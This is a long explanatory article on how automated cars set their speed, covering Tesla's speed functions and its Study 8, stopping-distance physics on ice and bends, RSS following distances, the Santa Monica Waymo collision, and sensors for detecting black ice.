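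In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the journalist Magid describes trying every profile except Mad Max and worrying about danger or tickets with all but two of them. Like the Electrek author, Magid objects to losing the setting that let drivers choose their own maximum speed. With that setting at a margin of 15 km/h, the Electrek author's Tesla would have stopped accelerating at about 65 km/h. The driver still pays any fine, but the profiles leave the decision about how much speeding is acceptable largely to the software.

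### Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed

Tesla's European cars do not have the profiles. The system sets a maximum speed based on the limit it detects, and two functions can raise it. The manual for these cars, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, defines the first, Speed Offset, as a fixed percentage above the detected limit. If the car detects a limit of L and the driver chooses an offset of p, the maximum is L × (1 + p). The largest offset was 50% until November 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority approved a cut to 10%, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The second function, Contextual Max Speed, has no such formula and continually adjusts the maximum based on what the cameras detect.

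The driving software chooses its own speed up to the maximum, and it may go slower for a bend or a vehicle ahead. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, contrasts this with cruise control, which holds whatever speed the driver sets. A 10% offset in a 100 km/h zone therefore permits 110 km/h without requiring it. In Finland, the maximum also cannot exceed 120 km/h on motorways.

Traficom reports two reasons for keeping Speed Offset. First, the system sometimes fails to identify the limit correctly, so the car could travel too slowly for the situation if the driver had no flexibility. Second, Tesla argues that a car travelling exactly at the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers don't obey it. Traficom adds that the function makes deliberate speeding possible, and that speeding is very common in Finland.

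These reasons call for different functions. Speed Offset does little to correct a misread limit because it adds a percentage to the wrong number. If the car reads 50 on a road where the limit is 100, a 10% offset lets it do 55, and even the old maximum offset of 50% would have allowed only 75. A driver who notices the mistake can raise the maximum speed with the scroll button on the steering wheel. Pressing the accelerator also works, but Tesla warns that the car may then not brake for obstacles.

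Contextual Max Speed could correct a large error in the detected limit by itself, since it does not have to stay within a percentage of that limit. Traficom describes it as adapting the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026) describes it more broadly, as adjusting to traffic flow.

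The narrower purpose of correcting an inaccurate limit is easier to defend, but the car cannot directly tell when the limit it is using is wrong. Faster surrounding traffic is one of the best clues, but traffic also moves faster when the limit is correct and drivers are ignoring it. Only a very large gap between the limit and the speed of traffic points clearly to a misread limit. A function that adapts equally to large and small gaps will correct some errors but also match a good deal of speeding.

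An automated driving system needs a better way to handle an uncertain speed limit, because nobody in the car can turn the scroll button to raise its speed when it is doing 50 on a motorway. One possible fallback is to match surrounding traffic until the system confirms the limit. Accurate maps and a second way of locating the car would make this fallback much less necessary.

### Tesla's Study 8

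The main evidence for Contextual Max Speed is Study 8 on the dashboard that Tesla prepared for its European approval. The company took 708 random driving samples from its European engineering fleet, on controlled-access roads and city streets. In each sample, Contextual Max Speed had raised the maximum above the limit the system had determined, the car was driving faster than that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead of or behind it.

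Tesla compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding traffic and with the speed of the fastest vehicle in it. It excluded 28 samples in which the car or the traffic median was below 25 km/h, leaving 680. The car was slightly faster than the median in 12 of these (1.8%) and was never faster than the fastest vehicle. The dashboard's summary gives this last result as 99.9% of cases instead of 100%, which would be consistent with a single exception among the 28 excluded samples.

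The result is some reassurance that the function would not make a Tesla the fastest car on the road. Even with no such case in 680 independent samples, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%, but that is still low. The study can't support Tesla's stronger conclusion that the function corrects for wrongly determined limits "without introducing excessive speeding behaviour".

The way Tesla chose the samples makes agreement with traffic likely. A sample needs only one nearby vehicle to qualify, and with only one, the median and fastest speeds are the same. If that vehicle is directly ahead, the Tesla can't outpace it for long without hitting it. If it is directly behind and has caught up, its driver has to match the Tesla's speed. Samples with several vehicles in different lanes would be a much better test. So would empty roads, which the study excludes, because there the function has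 to choose a speed from the road's appearance alone.

The more serious problem is that Tesla measured speeding against the limit its own system had determined. Suppose the system reads 50 on a road where the limit is 100, and the car does 93 among vehicles doing 95. The function has kept the car from driving dangerously slowly, and nobody is breaking the law. But if the limit really is 50 and the car does 64 among vehicles doing 65, the function has made the car speed. Study 8 counts both cases as successes, and its totals don't show how many of the 680 samples were of each kind. Looking up the posted limit at each location would answer this, and would be manageable for 680 samples.

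Matching traffic also doesn't establish that the car was safe. Study 8 did not compare these drives with similar ones in which the function was off, so it can't show whether the extra speed prevented any hard braking or close passes behind the car. A better experiment would switch the function on and off at random on the same roads, then count how often following drivers braked hard or came too close. It would also have to measure how the extra speed affected stopping distances and pedestrians, since driving faster could put pedestrians at greater risk even if it helped the traffic behind.

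Tesla's criteria for the samples don't include road conditions either. If a Tesla crossed the icy bridge in the example at 111 km/h, with Contextual Max Speed active and the vehicles around it travelling at 112 km/h, the crossing would count as another success.

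## The case for setting speed by visibility and grip

On the third view, a car should drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear, given its current grip. Unlike the posted limit or the speed of other traffic, this rule accounts for ice on the bridge.

The Vienna Convention already requires, roughly, that human drivers set their speed by visibility and grip. They judge that speed by feel, but software can calculate it. On a straight, dry road with a clear view of 200 m, the calculation gives about 188 km/h, so the result makes sense only as a ceiling alongside the posted limit.

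### Stopping distance on dry road and on ice

A car needs some time t to recognise a hazard and apply its brakes, and in that time it travels a distance v·t at its original speed. Then it brakes. The tyres can slow it with a force of at most μmg, where m is the car's mass and g is gravitational acceleration. Over a braking distance d_b, this force removes an amount of energy equal to μmg·d_b, and the car stops once that equals its kinetic energy, ½mv². The mass cancels, which leaves a braking distance of v²/(2μg). The whole stopping distance is therefore:

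d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and with a reaction time of half a second, the car covers 14 m before it brakes. It needs another 49 m to stop at a grip of 0.8, for a total of 63 m. At a grip of 0.1 it needs another 393 m, for a total of 407 m. Solving the equation for v gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within a given distance:

v = μg·(√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t)

To stop on the ice within the same 63 m, the car would have to travel at about 38 km/h. The middle rows of the table use typical grip values from *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey of research on driving in bad weather.

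| Road surface | Grip (μ) | Stopping distance from 100 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop in 63 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, good grip | 0.8 | 63 m | 100 km/h |
| Dry, average | 0.7 | 70 m | 94 km/h |
| Rain | 0.4 | 112 m | 73 km/h |
| Snow | 0.28 | 154 m | 62 km/h |
| Ice, average | 0.18 | 232 m | 51 km/h |
| Ice, poor grip | 0.1 | 407 m | 38 km/h |

The table's extremes are realistic. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025), which scores Finnish roads by how hard they are to drive on, uses a grip scale from 0.82 at best to 0.09 at worst.

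Quick reactions help much less on ice. Cutting the reaction time from 1.5 seconds to 0.5 saves 28 m at 100 km/h, which is 31% of the stopping distance on the dry road but only 6% on the ice. Braking also removes little speed on ice over a short distance. If a stationary car blocks the road 63 m ahead, a car doing 100 km/h stops just short of it at a grip of 0.8 but hits it at about 94 km/h at a grip of 0.1.

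The formula's speed limit depends on how far the car can see as well as on the ice. If the car can see 200 m of empty road across the bridge, the formula allows about 70 km/h even at a grip of 0.1. The car could stop for an obstacle from that speed, but a gust of wind or a sharp steering correction might still make it slide. A sensible planner would therefore drive somewhat below the formula's limit on ice, even with a long view.

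Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that gravity works against the brakes on a downhill road. At a grip of 0.1, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs almost 790 m to brake to a stop on a 5% downhill gradient, twice the distance it needs on a level road. On a 10% gradient, gravity pulls the car downhill with as much force as the tyres can resist, so the car can't stop.

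A car also has to finish slowing down before it reaches the ice. Slowing from 112 km/h to 38 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about ten seconds and 215 m of dry road. In the example, the bridge is a few hundred metres ahead, so the car has to decide almost at once.

### Bends

A car begins to slide off the road at the curve limit, v = √(μgR), the speed at which the sideways force required by a bend of radius R, mv²/R, equals the most that the tyres can supply, μmg. Grip that the tyres use for turning isn't available for braking, so a car taking an icy 300 m bend at its limit of about 62 km/h has no grip left to slow down with. At 50 km/h it has about three quarters of its braking force, and at 38 km/h it has more than 90%. To be able to stop for something around the bend, the car therefore has to travel well below the curve limit.

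### Following another car

On a busy road, the nearest thing in front of the car is usually another moving car, which can't stop instantly. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver assistance company Mobileye, calculated how much room this gives the car behind to stop. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts the legal duty of care into mathematical form so that engineers can prove that a car which follows the rules will not cause a collision.

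For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep at least this distance:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a_accel is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time, before it notices that the front car is braking.
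- b_min is the least deceleration that the rear car will achieve once it brakes.
- b_max is the greatest deceleration that the front car might achieve.

The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes as hard as it can. The rear car only has to keep a gap of at least the difference between them. If it gets closer than d_min, it has the time ρ to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again.

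Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a later study, confirmed the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Koopman and colleagues found a gap in the original formula, which compares only the two cars' stopping positions. A fast rear car with better brakes could have a calculated stopping position behind the front car's but still hit it before stopping, so they added a term for that case.

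These proofs assume that the car can brake at a rate of at least b_min. On ice with a grip of 0.1, it can't decelerate faster than about 1 m/s², so if its software still has b_min set to 6 m/s², the proofs are valid but don't apply to the car. Koopman and colleagues calculated the distances below at 90 km/h, with a response time of half a second and a front car that can brake at up to 1 g (9.81 m/s²). Each distance is for the worst braking in its range.

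| Rear car's braking | Required following distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4–0.5 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 695.3 m |

Suppose a car keeps the 40.5 m gap that is right for a dry road, but its grip is only 0.1 when the car in front makes an emergency stop at 1 g. In the worst case the formula covers, the following car would hit the stopped car at about 87 km/h.

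The huge distances come from a difference in grip between the cars. If both were on equally slippery ice at the same speed, their braking distances would cancel out, and the rear car would need little more than the 12.5 m it travels while responding. But equal grip isn't guaranteed. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a front car that brakes on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

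Following another car this way also departs from the strict rule of stopping within the road that is visibly clear. The car in front may swerve at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle that it was hiding. Under RSS, the rear car may assume this won't happen, because the front car is itself keeping a safe distance. Without that assumption, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate, a car doing 108 km/h with excellent brakes would have to stay about 45 m behind the car in front, and many drivers leave less. By the same reasoning, the gap would have to be about 460 m at a grip of 0.1. The assumption therefore saves much more room on ice, but it is also much more dangerous there if it turns out to be wrong.

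Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the braking values can differ for wet, icy and snowy roads, and that regulators should set reasonable ones. That is a fair answer for the formula, but the car still has to detect which kind of road it is on.

### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

Every such calculation depends on what other people might do. IEEE, an engineering association, addressed this in its standard IEEE 2846. In an overview prepared shortly before the standard was published, IEEE (2022) says developers must account for behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

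The standard describes common situations, such as following a vehicle, passing close to a cyclist, and approaching a junction where a building or a bus hides other road users. For each one, it lists the quantities that developers must bound. When the car follows another vehicle, they must decide how hard that vehicle might brake. When someone may be hidden, they must decide how fast that person might accelerate or brake and how sharply they might turn. A separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to find suitable values.

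These choices can vary widely. A research review that accompanies the standard lists an average of 1.5 m/s for pedestrians at a crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing outside one, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running, which is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. If a developer assumes the average speed, the car won't allow for running children, but assuming a sprinter's speed would make it drive so cautiously that it would hardly move.

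The standard is mainly about other road users, so it does little to solve the problem of ice. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, puts perception errors outside the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee safety. When IEEE prepared its overview, it knew of only two such numerical assumptions in regulation. Germany let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN rule for lane-keeping systems treated any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A car needs a friction coefficient of about 0.5 to brake at 5 m/s², so on ice it would slide long before reaching that threshold.

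### People the car cannot see

A parked van limits the view much as a bend does. The road ahead may be empty for 100 m, but the car can't detect whether anyone is about to step out from behind the van. Under a strict version of the rule, the car should be able to stop before reaching anyone who does.

Suppose the side of the car passes 1.5 m from a line of stopped vehicles. Someone who walks out at 1.5 m/s will be in its path after one second. If the car is far enough away, it can stop, and if it is close enough, its front will already have gone by. There is a dangerous range in between unless the car's stopping distance is no longer than the distance it travels in that second. With c for the sideways gap and u for the person's speed, this condition works out as:

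v ≤ 2μg·(c/u − t)

On a dry road with a reaction time of half a second, the limit is about 28 km/h. For a child running at 4.6 m/s, c/u is a third of a second, less than the car's reaction time, so no speed above zero meets the condition. Moving over to leave a gap of 3 m raises the limit for the running child to about 9 km/h. A car passing close to stopped vehicles could therefore hit a child who runs out, however slowly it goes, but it can make such a collision less likely and much less violent.

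Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are more permissive. They let a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump into the road, because a driver who assumed the worst about every hidden space could not drive normally. A car can therefore follow every rule of RSS and still hit a child who does jump out. RSS may be a reasonable way to assign responsibility for such a crash, but it is a poor guide to choosing a speed outside a school.

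### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The road was dry, and the car was driving away empty after just dropping off a passenger in front of the school. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

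Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran or walked quickly across the road, passing between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo was doing 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

The limit at that point was 25 mph (40 km/h), so the car was well within it. But the collision happened only about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone. The findings don't include the car's speed as it left that zone. It could have been doing 15 mph there and then accelerated gently to 17 mph, so the published facts don't establish that it broke the lower limit.

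Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes the event as a success for its system. The company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. According to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

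This is good evidence that the car reacted faster than a person would have. But the model starts the human driver at 17 mph in the same place, so it doesn't test whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful human driver would have adapted to the chaos of the school drop-off earlier, or taken another route, and would not have needed an emergency stop. Koopman also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

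In *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively*, a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, retired accident reconstructionist Jack Debes calculated that the car had 15.5 feet (4.7 m) to brake and would probably have stopped just in time if it had been going 16 mph.

The physics supports this. Braking equally hard over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes off 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car doing 15.9 mph would have stopped where the Waymo hit the girl, if it had braked equally hard over the same distance. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone that had just ended, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare. At the posted limit of 25 mph, it would have hit her at 19 mph or more.

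| Speed before braking | Approximate speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops short |
| 16 mph | Under 2 mph |
| 17 mph (actual) | 6 mph |
| 25 mph (posted limit) | At least 19 mph |

The comparison supports the view that the posted limit could not determine the safe speed here. It also favours Waymo, whose car was already driving 8 mph below the limit, since a person driving at the limit would probably have hurt the girl far more. But hindsight makes the case against 17 mph look stronger than it was, because 16 mph would also have been too fast if she had appeared a metre closer to the car.

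Debes proposes a more general rule, that a car passing a stopped car should go slowly enough to stop within the stopped car's length, and suggests 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed on a dry road, with a reaction time of half a second, a car stops in about 3.5 m, well under the length of most cars. On ice with a grip of 0.1 it would need more than 12 m, so it would have to slow to about 6 mph to stop within a car's length.

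Officials have not settled the dispute. Federal investigators at the NTSB said that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation while they determined the probable cause. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the investigators had concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, but their preliminary findings include no such conclusion.

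The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation within a week. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. This concerns the car's choice of speed, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. NHTSA has also asked the company whether its approach to school zones varies by location. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the January investigation without reporting any outcome.

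On the facts published so far, 17 mph was probably too fast by the standard of visibility and grip. The car was passing a line of stopped vehicles outside a school at drop-off time, and had just dropped off a passenger there itself. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the cameras caught her getting out of a car, the case for slowing down earlier would be even stronger.

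### Whether so much caution would stop traffic

The obvious objection is that there is always something a car can't see. Koopman and colleagues accept this, saying that if a car treated every parked vehicle as certain to hide a child about to run out, "we'd have gridlock 24 hours a day." Similarly, other drivers would not tolerate a car that left a kilometre-long gap ahead on a warm summer day in case the road turned out to be an icy hill.

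The rule adds little travel time if the car slows only for particular warning signs, but a lot if it slows as a general habit. Passing the Santa Monica queue at 10 mph instead of 17 would have taken about three seconds longer, if the five vehicles occupied 35 m of road. Driving at 10 mph instead of 25 along every street with parked cars would add more than two minutes per kilometre, and in many cities nearly every street has parked cars.

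Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own worst case, following distances and speeds. One set might cover a flat, dry, divided highway, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers can then prove the car is safe within each set, and the car switches sets as the evidence changes. On a street lined with parked cars in the middle of the night, it can assume a child is unlikely to appear. If children are about, it slows down, and if a ball rolls into the road, it slows to a crawl because a child may be chasing the ball.

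Koopman and colleagues suggest that such a car might at first stay below 20 km/h in a wide range of circumstances, because at that speed it can stop quickly and is unlikely to kill a pedestrian. It would go faster only where its developers had shown that it could do so safely. Early versions would be slow, but developers should bear the burden of proof.

This answers the objection about gridlock but gives up the guarantee that the car can always stop in time. A car that drives faster at night because children are rarely out will sometimes meet one. Somebody has to decide what chance of that is small enough to ignore, and neither the stopping-distance formula nor RSS can provide that number. A company can defend the decision more easily if it makes it openly for each set of conditions than if it leaves it implicit in a single speed setting for all streets.

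The scheme also depends on the car choosing the right set. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty remains, and they propose switching early. If the map shows a bridge ahead and the thermometer shows that the air is close to freezing, the car should slow down even if it has no direct information about the surface. In the example, that would bring the car down from 112 km/h in time. It would also slow the car for the same bridge on every cold morning when the surface is dry, unless the car can detect that it is dry.

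## Whether a car can detect black ice before reaching it

To avoid slowing for a dry bridge on every cold morning, a car needs evidence about that bridge's surface. Sensors aimed at the road ahead could provide it before the car arrives, and the tyres can provide it once they are on the bridge. Other cars and roadside equipment, where present, may provide it much earlier. Sensors aimed ahead would be the most useful because they would work on any road and for the first car of the morning, but their best published results come from a few metres away, from laboratories, or from roads with very little ice.

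Most cars on sale don't try to detect black ice before reaching it. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) explain in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* that automatic emergency braking calculates the time to a collision as if the road were dry, to avoid false alarms. According to AustriaTech's *SenseRoad_AD*, a summary of an Austrian research project, manufacturers design driver assistance systems mainly for dry roads and leave the driver to adapt to other conditions, which an automated driving system would have to do itself.

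### Recognising ice and estimating grip

Software that recognises ice classifies the road surface as, for example, dry, wet, snowy or icy, while software that estimates grip gives a value of μ. A car may need both. Black ice can have a μ of anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.26, so even when a car recognises it correctly, the braking distance from 100 km/h could be anywhere from about 150 m to 330 m.

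An error in μ also matters much more when grip is low. If the software estimates 0.8 on dry asphalt and the true value is 0.7, the car needs 7 m more to stop from 100 km/h than the software calculates. If the software estimates 0.3 on ice and the true value is 0.2, the car needs 66 m more.

The most important distinction is between black ice and a wet road, which look alike but on which cars need very different distances to stop. Many experiments leave out one of the two. A system that separates dry roads from snowy ones with 99% accuracy could still mistake black ice for water every time.

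### Colour and thermal cameras

Nearly every self-driving car already has colour cameras. A neural network can learn to recognise road surfaces in their images from brightness, colour and texture. Snow is bright and grainy, and a wet road is dark with streaks of reflected light. Black ice may show only as a slight shine, which a film of water would also produce. At night there may be too little light to see even that shine.

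Ice is harder to detect at a distance because a camera on a car views the road at a shallow angle. From 1.5 m above the road, a 5 m long patch of ice 100 m away has an apparent height of about 0.04 degrees, a twelfth of the width of the full moon. At 20 m, it appears about 20 times taller.

*Current Non-Contact Road Surface Condition Detection Schemes and Technical Challenges* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews a camera system that sorted roads into classes, including wet and icy, with an average accuracy of 97%. The system used the sky and surroundings as well as the road. The sky and surroundings help on a snowy day, but on a clear, dry morning they would do little to reveal ice on a shaded bridge.

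In *Connected Vehicle Winter Safety Improvement with Infrared Thermography Technology*, Zhu, Yang and Ramezanpour Kami (2025) tested colour and thermal cameras beside two highways in Utah. Their software for colour images correctly classified all 148 daytime test images as dry, wet or snowy. It had no class for ice because the researchers could not distinguish ice from snow in colour images.

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation the road gives off, which depends mainly on surface temperature. The Utah software searched for cold patches with sharp edges, which can indicate ice. At Parley's Summit on Interstate 80, it classified each of four surfaces, including ice, with more than 85% accuracy. Over a full storm in spring 2024, its output correlated with the recorded conditions at 0.81. It missed some hazards at night because it could not filter out images with passing vehicles.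 At the other site, near Park City, a coarser thermal sensor failed to detect ice at all.

This is good evidence that a camera can recognise ice on a real road, but the camera stayed in one place and viewed only one stretch of pavement. Zhu and colleagues also did not test black ice separately from other ice. Temperature alone can't prove that a road is icy, because pavement at −3 °C can be dry, and water and ice are both at about 0 °C while the water is freezing.

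### Polarisation and near-infrared light

Light becomes partly polarised when it reflects off smooth water or ice, meaning its waves vibrate more in one direction than in others. Rough, dry asphalt polarises light much less, so a camera with polarising filters can detect a film of water or ice on the road.

It is harder to tell whether the film is water or ice. Reflected light is most polarised at Brewster's angle, whose tangent equals the surface's refractive index. That angle is about 53.1° from the vertical for water and 52.6° for ice. To use the difference, engineers would have to keep the sensor aimed to within a fraction of a degree on a car that pitches whenever it brakes. A camera mounted 1.5 m up also views the road at Brewster's angle only 2 m ahead. At 50 m, light reflected off either surface would be only about 5% polarised.

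Some prototypes avoid part of this problem by also measuring how much light the surface scatters. Ma and colleagues report accuracies of around 90% for such devices, including one that required someone to turn a filter by hand for each measurement. Most had not been used outside the laboratory.

Near-infrared light offers a better way to separate ice from water, because they absorb some of its wavelengths by different amounts. Suppose a sensor shines light of wavelength λ through a film of thickness h, and the asphalt reflects it back through the film. The returning intensity is roughly:

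I(λ) = I₀ · e^(−2α(λ)h)

Here α(λ) is how strongly the film absorbs that wavelength, and the factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the film twice. I₀ is the intensity that would return without the film, which depends on the distance and on how dark the asphalt is. If I₀ is similar at two wavelengths, dividing one intensity by the other cancels it, and the ratio then depends only on the film's material and thickness. A thin film of one substance can give the same ratio as a thicker film of the other, so some sensors add a third wavelength.

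Ma and colleagues describe a system that used two wavelengths to recognise water, snow and ice with more than 90% accuracy. Its main limitation is range. Another near-infrared system in their review worked at 3–5 m, which a car doing 100 km/h covers in less than 0.2 seconds. The returning light weakens with the square of the distance, and farther ahead the beam meets the road at such a shallow angle that smooth ice reflects most of it away from the car.

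### Lidar and a map of grip ahead

Lidar also uses near-infrared light and has a much longer range. It measures how strongly each laser pulse returns, and water and ice absorb different amounts of light at its wavelength. But most lidars use only one wavelength, so they can't take a ratio between two wavelengths to correct for how dark the asphalt is. A weak return could mean ice, water or a newer, darker road surface.

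Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data*, combined lidar with colour and thermal cameras. They drove a research car for 1,538 km in Finland, mostly around the capital, with an optical sensor that estimated the grip of the road surface close to the car. Software matched each estimate to the pixels showing the same spot in an image taken moments earlier, when the spot was up to 50 m ahead. A neural network trained on these images learned to predict the grip at every pixel.

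The network's typical error in μ was 0.058 at test locations it had not trained on (a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes). But the car had visited many of these locations on the same days as the training locations, so the network could have learned to recognise the day's weather from the light. Maanpää and colleagues therefore tested it on three separate drives, where the error rose to between 0.097 and 0.112.

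On one of these drives, in the dark and in falling snow, the error was 0.097. Predicting the drive's average grip everywhere would have given an error of about 0.104. The network had evidently recognised a snowy road but detected little of the difference in grip between parts of it. On the wet and slushy drive, it did considerably better than that constant guess.

Even the low error on the main test doesn't show that the system can detect black ice. The data came mostly from dry, wet and snowy roads, and none of the separate drives was on black ice. The network also smoothed over sharp changes in grip, which is a serious weakness when the hazard is a single icy patch on a dry road. Its reference values came from the optical sensor, not from the tyres, and Maanpää and colleagues assume that, outside steady conditions, this sensor is accurate to about 0.1 at best.

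Lidar alone had an error of 0.0591 on the main test, almost the same as the 0.0589 for the colour camera alone. That is encouraging for driving at night, when a colour camera gets little light.

### Radar and microwaves

Radar works in darkness and fog, and many cars already have it. Liquid water changes a radar echo strongly, but ice lets much of the signal through to the asphalt, so a thin layer changes the echo only slightly.

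In *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this slight change is enough. They were responding to black-ice accidents that killed 95 people in South Korea between 2019 and 2023. In a climate chamber, they created six surface conditions, including thin ice, on 15 cm blocks of asphalt and concrete, and recorded the echoes with a 76–81 GHz radar.

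A neural network identified the condition of the asphalt block with 99.25% accuracy. For thin ice, it scored 0.98 on a measure that penalises both missed ice and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Simpler algorithms did worse, and the worst recognised only 5.5% of samples of ordinary ice on asphalt.

This is the strongest result for thin ice, but the echoes came from 17 cm away. Repeated measurements of the same few blocks may also have been in both the training and validation data, which would make the task easier than recognising ice on an unfamiliar road. The beam from a radar half a metre above the ground hits the road 50 m ahead at an angle of about half a degree, and smooth ice would reflect nearly all the signal away from the car. *Theoretical Study on Recognition of Icy Road Surface Condition by Low-THz Frequencies* (2021), which analyses icy soil roads at higher radar frequencies,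 attributes the shortage of research on real icy roads to the difficulty of testing outdoors.

Two sensors from the University of Michigan attracted attention in January 2026 as a way to warn drivers of black ice. One is a microwave sensor mounted flush with an aircraft's skin. Water or ice on top of it changes the frequency of its signal, so it detects ice on the aircraft and could not detect ice on a road ahead.

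The other sensor, which is more relevant to cars, fires three infrared lasers into a cloud, according to the University of Michigan's *Cars and planes could avoid hazardous ice and freezing rain with new sensors* (2026). Water and ice absorb the first two differently, so the ratio of the returning signals distinguishes them, as in the near-infrared road sensors. The third laser helps to measure droplet size. Tech Briefs' *Hybrid Optical-Microwave Sensor System for Aircraft and Automotive Ice Detection*, an entry to an engineering contest, reports that the developers have made a slightly different version for monitoring the road ahead of a vehicle.

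The team tested the pair on two aircraft. The university's announcement, which Wevolver (2026) republished, gives no range or accuracy for ice on a road. It also discloses that the university and the lead researcher, Nilton Renno, have a financial interest in the company that developed the optical sensor. The physics is sound, but on a road the sensor would have to detect ice on dark asphalt from a shallow angle, which it does not have to do in a cloud.

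Combining sensors may help. The Austrian project paired a camera that times reflected light with software that estimates grip from the car's motion, and the combination beat either one alone in every scenario tested. The camera reliably measured films of water, but AustriaTech reports that it did not fully reach the expected range and was not robust enough against vibration. ROADVIEW, a larger European project that ran for four years and cost €9.7 million, finished in August 2026. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* lists road grip estimation among the project's technologies and gives figures for lidar filtering, but not for grip estimation.

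### Measuring grip through the tyres

Tyres measure the quantity that matters, but only where they touch the road. When a wheel drives the car forward, it turns slightly faster than the car's speed would require, and when it brakes, it turns slightly slower. Engineers call this difference slip:

κ = (Rω − v)/v

Here R is the wheel's radius, ω is its rotation speed, and v is the car's speed. The force between tyre and road increases with slip until the tyre reaches its maximum grip, after which more slip produces no more force. A car can therefore measure μ only at that maximum. Below it, the car can determine only that μ is at least high enough to supply the current force.

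Gentle driving reveals little about how slippery a road is because it needs so little grip. A typical 1,600 kg car needs roughly 450 N to hold 100 km/h on a level road. If the front wheels provide all of that force and carry half the car's weight, they need a friction coefficient of about 0.06, which both black ice and dry asphalt can provide. Braking at 2.5 m/s² would need about 0.25, so if the tyres held, the car could rule out most black ice at that spot. But braking on dry road before the bridge doesn't show whether the bridge is icy.

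Some systems try to infer grip from the slight tyre slip in gentle driving, because the relationship between force and slip can vary with the surface. The signal is weak, and temperature, tyre wear and inflation pressure also affect it. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* adds that the force-slip relationship does not always match the available grip, so estimates can be wrong.

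The same paper compares methods that estimate μ during a drive with one that estimates it afterwards. The second method calculates the grip at moments when slip exceeded 15%, then fits a curve through the results to estimate μ along the whole route. Its average error was 0.05, against about 0.10 for the best live method and 0.29 for the worst. However accurate, its estimates could help only cars that came later. The comparison used a simulation with deliberately sharp acceleration, braking and steering, because every method needed the tyres to come close to their limit. Ordinary driving would provide far fewer measurements.

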